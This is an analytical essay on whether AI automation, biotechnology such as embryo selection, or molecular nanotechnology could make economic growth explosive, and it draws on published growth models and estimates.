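Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a more general formula for producers who can partly replace one input with another. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily they can do so. An elasticity of zero means that inputs must be used in fixed proportions. At any value below one, every input remains essential, while above one, enough of one input can replace another entirely. The last column of the table applies their formula with an elasticity of 0.5. The 7% for energy is only an illustration.

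| What becomes free | Share of income | Output multiplied by, in fixed proportions | Output multiplied by, with elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Energy | 7% | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Manufacturing | 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Human labour | two thirds | 3 | 9 |

The software figure comes from the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In a summary of a talk about their work, Balsinde (2026) reports that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 2%. Free labour would be worth several decades of ordinary world growth, compared with about two years for free energy on the table's stricter assumption.

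So the shares distinguish AI from a technology that makes one small sector cheaper, although a small sector may matter more than its share suggests if producers can substitute easily. But every gain in the table happens only once. Energy, for example, can't get cheaper once it is free. If output tripled in four years, growth would average 32% a year, above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The same tripling over 30 years would add less than 4% a year, and the extra growth would then stop.

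The labour row also assumes that the economy's other inputs stay fixed. Former workers cannot turn into land or factories, so if proportions really were fixed, free labour would add nothing until there was more of everything else. But machine workers could build factories and more machine workers. If they did, the other inputs would not stay fixed, and the gain need not be a one-off.

### Inputs that grow when output grows

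Davidson makes this into a theory of growth. He calls an input "accumulable" if its stock rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can invest more in them. Until the demographic transition, people were accumulable too, and so was technology, because more people produced more ideas.

Growth can speed up when every important input can be accumulated. If a country builds an exact copy of every factory and finds an equally skilled worker for every job in it, output doubles. The stock of ideas doesn't have to double, because both sets of factories can use the same designs, a point Davidson takes from the economist Paul Romer. If the larger population also comes up with some new ideas, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns. The larger output then supports a still larger workforce, and each round of growth is faster than the one before.

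After the demographic transition broke the ideas feedback loop, more output still led to more machines, but machines alone have diminishing returns. Davidson's example is a country that keeps handing out laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually there is nobody left to use them. An AI system that could replace the person as well as the laptop would remove this limit. More output would again lead to more labour, in the form of AI systems, and so to more ideas.

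A condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive shows how much difference this makes. Growth accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1

Here β measures how strongly output responds to the physical inputs that investment can increase. If doubling them doubles output, β is 1. The 0.32 measures how strongly technology responds in the long run to more research, and comes from a 2020 study of American data by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Elsewhere in their review, Erdil and Besiroglu give capital a weight of 0.3 and labour a weight of 0.7. If investment can increase only capital, β is 0.3, the sum of β and 0.32 is 0.62, and growth does not accelerate. If machines can do people's work too, β rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32, so doubling the inputs eventually multiplies output by about 2.5.

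In simple models of this kind, an input's weight equals its share of income, so Hanson's income shares give the weights. If an input with a 7% share became accumulable, the sum would rise only from 0.62 to 0.69. Labour's share is large enough to take the sum past 1.

Energy would not make even that small difference, because a richer country can already invest in more power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu do not expect explosive growth from fusion power, even if it becomes cheap. They argue that labour is unusual because it is a main driver of production and investment cannot multiply it. This seems a better reason to single out AI than the size of the wage bill alone, because it explains why growth would keep accelerating after the first gain.

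This view is only as good as the growth theory behind it. Davidson thinks it is about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. He also says that most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the industrial revolution instead of increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu would give some weight to theories that treat institutions as the deeper cause of growth. If those theories are right, a larger workforce might achieve less. And no one has observed a modern economy that could expand its workforce by reinvesting output, so every forecast of this kind applies the models outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

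### Why automation also needs rising productivity

Full automation does not guarantee fast growth. In the simplest model, machines do all the work and output is proportional to the number of machines. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output, each unit of capital produces A units of output a year, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

growth = sA − δ

Suppose the economy saves a quarter of its output, its capital is worth three years of output (so A is 1/3) and 5% of the capital wears out each year. It then grows by 3.3% a year, about as fast as today's economy, even though nobody works. If it instead saves half its output and its capital produces its own value every year (so A is 1), it grows by 45% a year.

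| | A = 1/3 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 25% of output | 3.3% a year | 20% a year |
| Saves 50% of output | 11.7% a year | 45% a year |

If A stays at 1/3, even an economy that saved all its income would grow by only 28% a year, just below Davidson's threshold. The appendix to Hanson's 1998 essay has essentially the same equation, but he counts people's skills as capital. His figures for 1995 are a savings rate of 56%, an A of 15% and depreciation of 5%, which again give growth of about 3.4% a year.

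The case for explosive growth therefore depends on how much a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computer hardware for one costs about $15,000, based on prices when they wrote and a best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year without any new ideas, provided that depreciation was small. This corresponds to an A of 1.5 in the equation above.

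But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also a serious estimate, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would look unlikely at that price. They add that hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut them tenfold in a little over eight years. Their calculation leaves out robot bodies, and some industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. It also holds the price of computation constant, however many chips the new economy buys. The estimate shows that explosive growth is possible with plausible numbers, but it would be a mistake to treat the $15,000 as a forecast.

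If machine workers start out expensive, growth depends on how quickly productivity improves. With a savings rate of 25%, the economy grows 30% a year only once productivity, A, reaches 1.4, more than four times its starting value of 1/3. That takes about 72 years if productivity rises 2% a year, and about 15 if it rises 10% a year. For growth to become explosive soon after automation, the ideas feedback loop would also have to speed up productivity growth.

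### Ideas are getting harder to find

One objection is that research has been producing less for the same effort. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has needed exponentially more research effort to keep productivity growing at a constant rate. If each discovery makes the next one harder, adding researchers might achieve little.

The condition above already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since the 0.32 comes from the same study. Without that effect, the number would be higher. Davidson replies that a research workforce made of machines could grow faster and faster, and that under realistic assumptions this outweighs the increasing difficulty. The reply seems sound for an economy where machines can do every job. If other things limit production, much depends on how far β falls below 1, and it can't fall below 0.68.

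The objection also has a historical version, in which growth may have stopped accelerating because discoveries became harder, and the fall in birth rates was a coincidence. If so, machine workers might not make growth accelerate again. Davidson tested this with several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century if population had continued to respond to output, even with research as hard as it was. Without that response, acceleration would have ended even if research had been much easier. He still thinks it is reasonable to be unsure, and it is, because his test relies on the kind of model whose account of history is in dispute.

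A harder case for the theory is an economy in which machines do all the research but people still make the goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth in such an economy can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Davidson's main reply is that the machine researchers would work out how to automate the production of goods too. He adds that research has had much better returns in computer hardware and machine learning software than in general, and that these two fields determine how cheaply an economy can add machine workers. But the main reply assumes that enough research can automate any physical job, and someone who raises this objection is unlikely to accept that.

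### Bottlenecks

The most serious objection is one Hanson raised in 1998. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which every task is essential, so output depends on the "weak links", the tasks hardest to improve. In the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and growth does not accelerate.

Labour also keeps earning about two thirds of all income, even as the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them, as happened with food, and spend more on what only humans can do. This weakens the argument from income shares, because wages could remain two thirds of income after machines have taken over nearly every present job. Hanson's result requires machines to replace labour in the tasks that become expensive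 later, as well as in those that are expensive now.

Davidson accepts that a few tasks could block explosive growth even after very impressive progress in AI, but he gives several reasons why they might not. If machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, say a half, then two thirds, then three quarters, growth can accelerate even though automation is never complete. Growth could also surge for years before the remaining tasks seriously constrained it. People might keep some jobs, such as those of priests, athletes and carers, because customers prefer a person to do them. Davidson argues that any group without this preference could then grow explosively and eventually dominate the world economy.

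Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating three quarters of all tasks would multiply output by eight, even if machines could never do the rest and producers could hardly substitute other things for them (an elasticity of one third). Output would grow by about 30% a year if this took eight years, but by only 6% if it took 35. They think that 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition to full automation, so on their own pessimistic assumptions the growth rate depends on how fast automation happens. They reply that a steady pace of automation would concentrate growth at the end, when machines take over the last and most valuable tasks, but that would happen only if machines eventually do take over those tasks.

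Land and energy could also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, and that cities and other built-up areas could expand almost a hundredfold. If land use had to grow in proportion to output, an economy growing 30% a year would run out of room in about 18 years. By then output would have grown about a hundredfold, so land would limit growth only after an explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that such shortages would prevent explosive growth. They say the same of regulation, although they think regulation could delay it.

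In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) used a model and a set of statistical tests to estimate that very fast growth was a century or more away. In the model, growth can rise without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above one. If it is below one, better computers eventually stop mattering for growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth became enormous after about 70 years.

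He then applied six tests to American data. Four were negative or ambiguous. One of these directly tested whether capital can easily replace labour, and he could not distinguish the elasticity of substitution from one. Productivity growth was not rising, and had averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The other two tests were weakly positive, because capital's share of income was rising and so was information technology's share of capital. If the trend in capital's share of income continued, the share would reach 80% around 2100, about the level at which growth passed 20% a year in his simulation.

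Davidson takes these results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but they barely change his view of the second half of the century. That seems fair, because the tests use broad categories in which a small, fast-growing part of the computer industry would hardly show up. They also measure how well machines replaced people up to about 2015, whereas the theory is about what would happen if machines became much better at it. Still, Nordhaus's data are a good reason not to assume that computers in general were already bringing explosive growth closer.

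### The growth models of 2026

A more detailed model now supports the weak-link objection. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti first measured the effects of automation in important sectors of the American economy. Within individual tasks, the productivity of machines had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The main benefit of automation came from moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

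Jones and Tonetti then built a model of the future in which firms gradually automate both the production of goods and research itself, and fitted it to this history. In the model, growth accelerates, as Davidson's argument implies, but very slowly. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The 2040 figure amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of additional growth a year.

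In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones says AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate. But he points out that a person now has about 100 million times as many transistors on their desk as in the 1970s and is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses his reasons for expecting a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

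Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The assumed pace of automation also matters a great deal. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

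Growth of 13% would be faster than China's average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and China could copy technology from richer countries. So a model built around weak links can still produce a radical change if its authors assume fast enough progress in machines. The slow results depend on the future resembling the decades used to fit the model, when people still did the tasks that machines could not. That assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it can't show how soon machines will be able to do those tasks.

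### What follows for AI

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all the work that people do, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's estimate is similar, at more than one third. The weak-link models are a good reason to lean towards the lower of these figures, or to expect a long delay between capable AI and fast growth, but they do not make explosive growth implausible if automation becomes complete.

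These estimates assume that AI systems can replace human workers. To get the chance of explosive growth through AI, Davidson has to multiply his figure of about one third by the chance that such systems arrive in time. He puts that chance at more than 30%, so the result is more than 10%. The one third comes from growth theory, but the 30% comes from surveys of AI researchers, estimates of the brain's computing power and the history of similar research projects. If he had put the chance of such AI at 1%, the same economic argument would have led to a result of about a third of 1%.

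The argument also does not depend on the substitute for human work being AI in the usual sense. Any substitute would do if it were cheap and an economy could copy it as fast as needed. Davidson mentions emulated brains and even artificial wombs as other ways to make the workforce accumulable again. Hanson, who gave labour's share of income such importance, did not expect ordinary AI research to succeed soon. In the 2004 essay that Finney circulated, he thought that at the existing rate of progress it could take programmers centuries to write software able to do almost everything people do.

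## The view that biotechnology could restart acceleration through more or abler people

If growth stopped accelerating because output no longer brings more workers, biotechnology might one day help by supplying more people, abler people, or people who work for longer. Any of these could add to research. Biotechnology is the alternative to AI that best fits the growth theory, since it would act on the same ideas feedback loop. Most biological proposals, however, would strengthen the link from people to ideas rather than restore the link from output to people, which Davidson considers broken. They would therefore give the economy a one-off gain, without the renewed acceleration that restoring the broken link could bring.

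### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents could then choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, a test score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

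Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples for *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) and found that the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 IQ points more than a random one, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues put the gain at about 3 points from ten embryos, and 2.5 points from the five that a typical IVF cycle produces.

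Nearly all of this gap comes from the quality of the score. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a score that captures everything genes contribute to IQ, whereas the one that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3% of the variation. In a model like theirs,

average gain = 15 × √(v / 2) × e

Here v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves v because siblings vary genetically only half as much as unrelated people. The term e is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

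| Share of variation the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The top row roughly matches Karavani and colleagues' result, and the bottom row gives Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points. The rows in between show how much people disagree about the best score anyone could build from common genetic variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimates that these variants explain at least 33% of the variation, which gives a limit of 9 points from ten embryos. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at 6 points, or about 14% of the variation. Karavani and colleagues expected about 7 points once researchers had genetic data on ten million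 people.

Real families would gain less than these averages suggest, partly because some embryos fail to implant and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allows for such losses in two groups of IVF patients, the gain with the best polygenic score of 2016 falls to 0.4 IQ points in one group and 0.7 in the other. Parents would probably also want to select for health, and selecting for four unrelated traits at once halves the gain in each.

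Even a good genetic score predicts an individual child's traits poorly. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with adult children, using a score for height that was far more accurate than the one for IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. They also warn that selecting for IQ would slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because some variants affect both IQ and these disorders.

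### What companies and regulators had reached

By 2025, several companies were selling polygenic scores for embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* compares their claims and explains the main way those claims can mislead. A score can look accurate across a whole population because it picks out people from well-off families, but parents choosing among their embryos need a score that distinguishes between siblings. Researchers therefore have to test it on siblings.

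A reader's comment at Aporia Magazine reports that the company Herasight's online calculator predicts a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, if the chosen one implants. By the formula above, this requires a score that explains about 18% of the variation. The Infinitesimal gives 4.9% for scores published in 2022, so 18% would be a large advance. It is also slightly above the maximum that The Infinitesimal gives as possible. A second-hand report of a company's own calculator is weak evidence that the advance is real.

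Direct evidence from the children is a long way off. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the first baby from multi-trait screening to mid-2020, so that child is now about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the practice as experimental and says most of the data come from modelling. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. When Karavani and colleagues wrote, Israel and China did not allow selection for traits, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, and the United States did not regulate the matter.

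### From IQ points to research

Three IQ points would make little difference to one child, but a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of exceptional people. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by three points and the spread stayed the same, that share would nearly double.

The next table is based on the generous assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the number of people with IQs above 145. It shows how many times larger that number would be if parents used embryo selection for a tenth of all children, or for every child. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF. The figure in brackets is how long American research effort would take to grow by the same factor at its long-run rate of 4.3% a year.

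| Average gain among selected children | A tenth of children selected | All children selected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.1 times (2 years) | 1.9 times (15 years) |
| 7 points | 1.3 times (7 years) | 4.2 times (34 years) |
| 11.5 points | 1.8 times (15 years) | 9.5 times (53 years) |
| 30 points | 13 times (60 years) | 118 times (113 years) |

With the 2019 score and realistic use, embryo selection would raise research effort by about as much as two years of growth at America's past rate. If the score were perfect and used for every child on Earth, the gain would equal about half a century of that growth. Research effort grew at that rate from 1930 to 2014, but growth in income per person did not accelerate.

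The past rise in IQ scores is another reason for caution. *SRG 4*, a guide for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the 20th century. Each decade, the whole population gained roughly what selection among ten embryos would have offered in 2019, but economic growth did not speed up. The comparison is loose, because better nutrition and changes in family size may have raised test scores without raising research ability by as much.

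Drugs that help adults think would work sooner. A passage quoted by a reader on Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical safe drug that improves thinking by 1%. If all ten million of the world's scientists took it, the effect would be like adding 100,000 scientists. The drug would probably be good value, but research effort used to grow by 1% about every three months.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

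The last row of the table requires a gain that no couple could get from one set of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom describe a way to accumulate it, called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take the place of a human generation, and the eggs and sperm would mature in six months or less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) dates the first description of the idea to 2009. Sparrow's *In vitro eugenics* (2013) discusses the same process as a way for scientists to produce several human generations in the lab.

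Twelve rounds would take about six years, compared with three centuries for ordinary reproduction at 25 years a generation. If each round gave the 3.4 points that the formula predicts for ten embryos and the 2019 score, the total would be about 40 points. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because selection uses up the genetic differences it works on. Researchers also built the scores from people with ordinary combinations of genes, so nobody knows how well the scores would predict far outside that range.

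The method also depends on making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which biologists cannot yet do reliably in humans. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* calls this the main obstacle. *Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived In Vitro Gametogenesis and Synthetic Embryos* says that major biological obstacles remain, but also that stem-cell eggs would let parents choose among many more embryos in a single round. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts repeated selection more than ten years away, at a guessed cost of $1 million to $100 million. A programme could spread that cost over many children, but Shulman and Bostrom expect the children to be less closely related to the parents who raise them, which might put people off.

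Iterated selection comes closer than a single round to restoring a feedback loop. A richer society could pay for more rounds, increasing ability until it ran out of useful genetic variation. Abler geneticists might also invent better methods of selection. A commenter on *SRG 4* makes this argument by replacing the machines with people in a famous passage about machines that design better machines. The argument works fairly well for people, but the process would be slower because each new generation of geneticists would have to grow up before it could improve the methods.

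### Editing, cloning and artificial wombs

Gene editing, like selection, would strengthen the link from people to ideas, and it could add variants that neither parent carries. *embryo editing* calculates from a 2015 study that changing 15 variants would add about 6 points, and changing 30 about 14. These numbers are likely too high because the calculation uses the study's strongest results, and selecting the strongest results from noisy data favors overestimates. A polygenic score can use variants that merely sit near the ones that affect the brain, but an editor has to find and change the ones that have the effect. Each edit may also damage the cell. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says that the technique does not yet extend to more than a few edits.

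Cloning avoids the problem of prediction because the donor's abilities are already known. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that clones of the most exceptional living donors would average 45 to 60 IQ points above the population mean, after allowing for the part of the donor's ability that did not come from genes. It also describes cloning on any significant scale as unlikely, since many countries ban it and few parents would want a child related to only one of them or to neither. A clone of a great physicist would still need an education and might not choose physics.

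Artificial wombs are the proposal that most directly addresses the broken link Davidson describes between income and population growth. If an economy could turn output into people without relying on parents to want more children, population would again rise with income. But pregnancy is only a small part of what a child costs. Someone has to feed, house and teach the child for two decades, and rich societies already find that hard to pay for. Artificial wombs would therefore restore the link only if combined with some way of raising children on a very large scale.

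Even then, children take too long to grow up for explosive growth. Suppose a generation takes 25 years. If each adult is replaced by two, the workforce grows by 2.8% a year, and if each is replaced by ten, by 9.6%. To grow by 30% a year, it would need about 700 children per adult.

### Longer working lives

Longer careers would increase the number of researchers working at any one time. If scientists who now work from 25 to 65 could stay productive until 85, the research workforce would eventually be 50% larger. Growth of 4.3% a year would produce the same increase in about ten years.

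The gain from longer careers would begin much sooner than any gain from embryos, because the people are already trained, but it would build slowly. If about a fortieth of the workforce retires each year, a treatment that stopped all retirements would add about 2.5% of the original workforce a year for two decades. Older scientists might keep the best posts and defend the ideas they are known for, so the number of new ideas could rise by less than the number of scientists. A treatment that could extend careers repeatedly would not be limited to a one-time gain, but even without retirements the workforce would still depend on births to grow quickly.

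### The delay

An embryo that parents select in 2027 would be 22 in 2050, about the age when research careers begin. Selected people would at first make up only a small part of the research workforce. Replacing the whole workforce takes about 40 years, so a programme that started immediately would have its full effect around 2090. If the selected children have children at 27 and also select embryos, the second generation would start research in the late 2070s and the third in the 22nd century.

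Laboratory selection would change this timetable less than its speed suggests. If the technique worked by 2037 and a laboratory then spent six years on twelve rounds of selection, the resulting children would begin research in about 2066. They might be far abler than anyone selected in the ordinary way, but they would still take 22 years to grow up and train. If they then found a better method, the first children born through it would reach universities in the late 2080s at the earliest.

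Unlike people, software doesn't have to grow up. Once a program can do a researcher's job, its owner can copy it, training included, onto any suitable computer in minutes or hours. The supply of computers then limits how many copies can run. On Erdil and Besiroglu's lower estimate of what a machine worker costs, the number of machine workers could double in less than three years. Even if a higher cost slowed the doubling to once every ten years, that number would still grow faster than the human population ever has.

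The delay also makes the biological route easier to forecast. For scientists born after large-scale embryo selection to change the world economy before 2060, their parents must start choosing embryos within about ten years, using methods that already exist or nearly do. Each of those methods offers a few IQ points. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though they thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make very large changes possible.

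### Could a slow transformation still count?

A defender of biotechnology can reply that a change can be slow and still be transformative. The industrial revolution also took longer than a decade. In Roodman's data, world growth took about five centuries to rise tenfold, and few dispute that the result was transformative.

The table gives a rough idea of what a successful programme might do. Suppose laboratories gave a tenth of all children an extra 30 points, and research effort therefore rose thirteenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of 0.32 for the effect of research on technology, which implies that technology would eventually be 2.25 times as advanced as otherwise. If the whole gain arrived during the 40 years it takes to replace the workforce, technology would grow about 2 percentage points a year faster. That would roughly double growth in income per person in the leading countries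 for a few decades.

Biotechnology is a poor candidate for explosive growth, but it could still bring as much change as the industrial revolution did, only more slowly. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Such a population would surely count as a transformation of human life, even if economic output never grew by more than 5% a year. But most of its members would live in the next century, and forecasts of transformative AI are about this century.

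### Talent that already exists

The cheapest way to add able researchers may not require new biology. The economist Chad Jones points out that many talented people never get the chance to do research. China and India have about a third of the world's population and have only recently begun to contribute at the scientific frontier, and for most of history nearly every country kept women out of science. Better schools and fairer hiring would bring in people who already have the ability that embryo selection tries to create.

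Wider access to education would also add researchers sooner than embryo selection would. A girl who enters secondary school in 2027 could begin research before 2040, at least ten years ahead of a child born from an embryo selected in the same year. If better access tripled the number of researchers in the world, it would add about 26 years' worth of growth at the old American rate, more than selecting every child for a gain of 3 points would. However, this source of growth ends once everyone with the ability and the wish to do research is doing it. Rich countries have already used part of it, since the number of researchers rose in the 20th century partly because access to universities widened.

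Gains in both the number and the ability of people may be needed just to keep growth from slowing. Davidson expects the number of researchers to grow more slowly as population growth falls during this century, and the standard models then predict slower growth in income per person. Wider education and modest embryo selection could offset some of that decline for several decades without accelerating growth.

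## The view that nanotechnology or new energy sources could do it

Machines take much less time to build than people take to grow up and train, and advocates of nanotechnology expect factories that could copy themselves within hours. Some writers on energy think progress has been slow since the 1970s because energy use stopped growing, and that fusion, new reactors or cheap solar power could speed progress up again. Economists often answer that manufacturing and energy are too small a part of the economy to transform it. This argument is stronger against cheap energy than against self-copying factories, and someone using it in 1700 would have failed to foresee how much coal would change the economy.

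### Drexler's factories

Most manufacturing today works on materials in bulk. Chemists mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random, and machinists cut or mould the result. K. Eric Drexler proposes building from the bottom up instead, through atomically precise manufacturing. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) describes tiny devices that bind reactive molecules and guide them to chosen points on a growing structure, where they react. Other devices join the finished pieces into larger and larger ones, up to objects a person can pick up. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler", a machine that could make anything, though critics have accused him of promising one.

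Drexler worked out the details in a 1992 textbook, *Nanosystems*. According to Open Philanthropy, he thought one device could perform more than a million assembly operations a second. He also thought a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours and 47 minutes), and that factories could double the capital stock in the same time.

Such small machines can work this fast because they have so little to move. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the book's assembler arm at 4 million atoms. If each operation adds one atom, the arm can place that many atoms in four seconds. A real factory would also need frames, motors and pipes, but three hours is 2,700 times as long. For comparison, a well-fed *E. coli* bacterium divides about every 20 minutes.

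Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe Drexler's factory as a group of specialized devices. No device can reproduce alone, but together they can make every part that any of them needs, so the factory can expand or build a second factory.

If factories like this made most of the world's capital, the capital stock could grow explosively. Growth of 30% a year means doubling every 2.6 years. Drexler's factories could be 8,000 times slower than he calculated and still keep up with that rate.

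Even the more modest designs are fast. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas assumes a 10 kg household machine that costs $4,400 and makes 1 kg of goods an hour. Used half the time for ten years, it would add about $0.10 per kilogram to the cost of its products. If it could make all its own parts, it would copy itself in ten hours, and given enough materials, energy and space, the machine and its copies would weigh a billion tonnes after about 15 days.

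Freitas and J. Storrs Hall, who cofounded a company that made software for designing nanomachines, each estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. That would correspond to an American GDP of four quadrillion dollars a year, about 160 times the actual figure, according to *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022).

### Jones's objections and the 2006 review

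Richard Jones, a physicist who works on nanotechnology, doubts that machinery can shrink this far and still work. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), he listed the main difficulties and the research that might settle each one.

| Problem | Jones's worry | What he asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond clusters end up with a graphite-like coating | Quantum-chemistry calculations for specific machine parts |
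| Thermal noise | At room temperature the parts constantly flex, which spoils the close fit that machinery needs | Simulations in which both the machine and its mountings shake |
| Friction | The parts have a lot of surface for their size, and some of Drexler's friction estimates are far below what simulations give | Use of newer research on friction, and simulations of simple moving machines |
| Motor | Drexler's electric motor exists only in outline | A design that specifies every atom, and tests of it |
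| Contamination | Stray water or oxygen would damage the works, but a factory has to take in materials | A valve that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out the rest |
| Route | Drexler would begin with soft, wet machines like those in cells and move on to hard, dry ones, which need incompatible designs | A concrete plan for the transition |

These gaps in the case for the technology don't prove that it is impossible. In the comments under the post, Jones said he would reject a $50 million development programme but fund $2 million of preliminary studies. Supporters responded to a later article of his in a letter published in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called several of his points known research challenges, "not showstoppers", and said, for instance, that a nanorobot's gears would sit inside sealed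 housings. That would protect the gears, but a factory must let materials in, and Jones expects trouble there.

Some of the six problems matter more than others for a forecast of growth. Even if friction made a factory run a thousand times more slowly, it could still double fast enough for explosive growth, but unstable parts or contamination could stop it from working at all. Running costs matter too. In a comment under his post *Coming soon (or not)*, Jones said that some industries already use extreme vacuums or liquid helium, but called these processes "very, very painful and expensive".

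In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones says he thinks "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits and that the question is how best to achieve it. He objects to copying ordinary engineering at the scale of atoms, which he calls "very much more difficult than many of Drexler’s followers think" in an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*.

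The US Congress had asked for an independent assessment of whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful products. The resulting chapter, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), also considers Drexler's factories. It explains why simple self-assembly would not be enough to make anything very complicated. If a process makes one error per million steps, a product that takes ten million steps would come out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells avoid this by sorting and correcting parts as they go.

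The committee thought practical factories of Drexler's kind would need to make very few errors, run very fast and use energy with near-perfect efficiency. His arguments used accepted science, but experimenters had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas. The committee concluded that the performance such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which was right but came 54 years before the first satellite.

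### How far the field has got

Few experiments have tested whether Drexler's factories could be built. Rintamaki lists five steps toward them: placing atoms mechanically, building a three-dimensional structure that way, building a motor, building an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. When he wrote in 2024, only the first step was firmly established. In 1990, Don Eigler at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's logo at 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2003, a Japanese group picked up and put down single silicon atoms at 78 degrees above absolute zero. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a set of tools for building with diamond, but Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed it up. He thinks Drexler's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler's book suggests.

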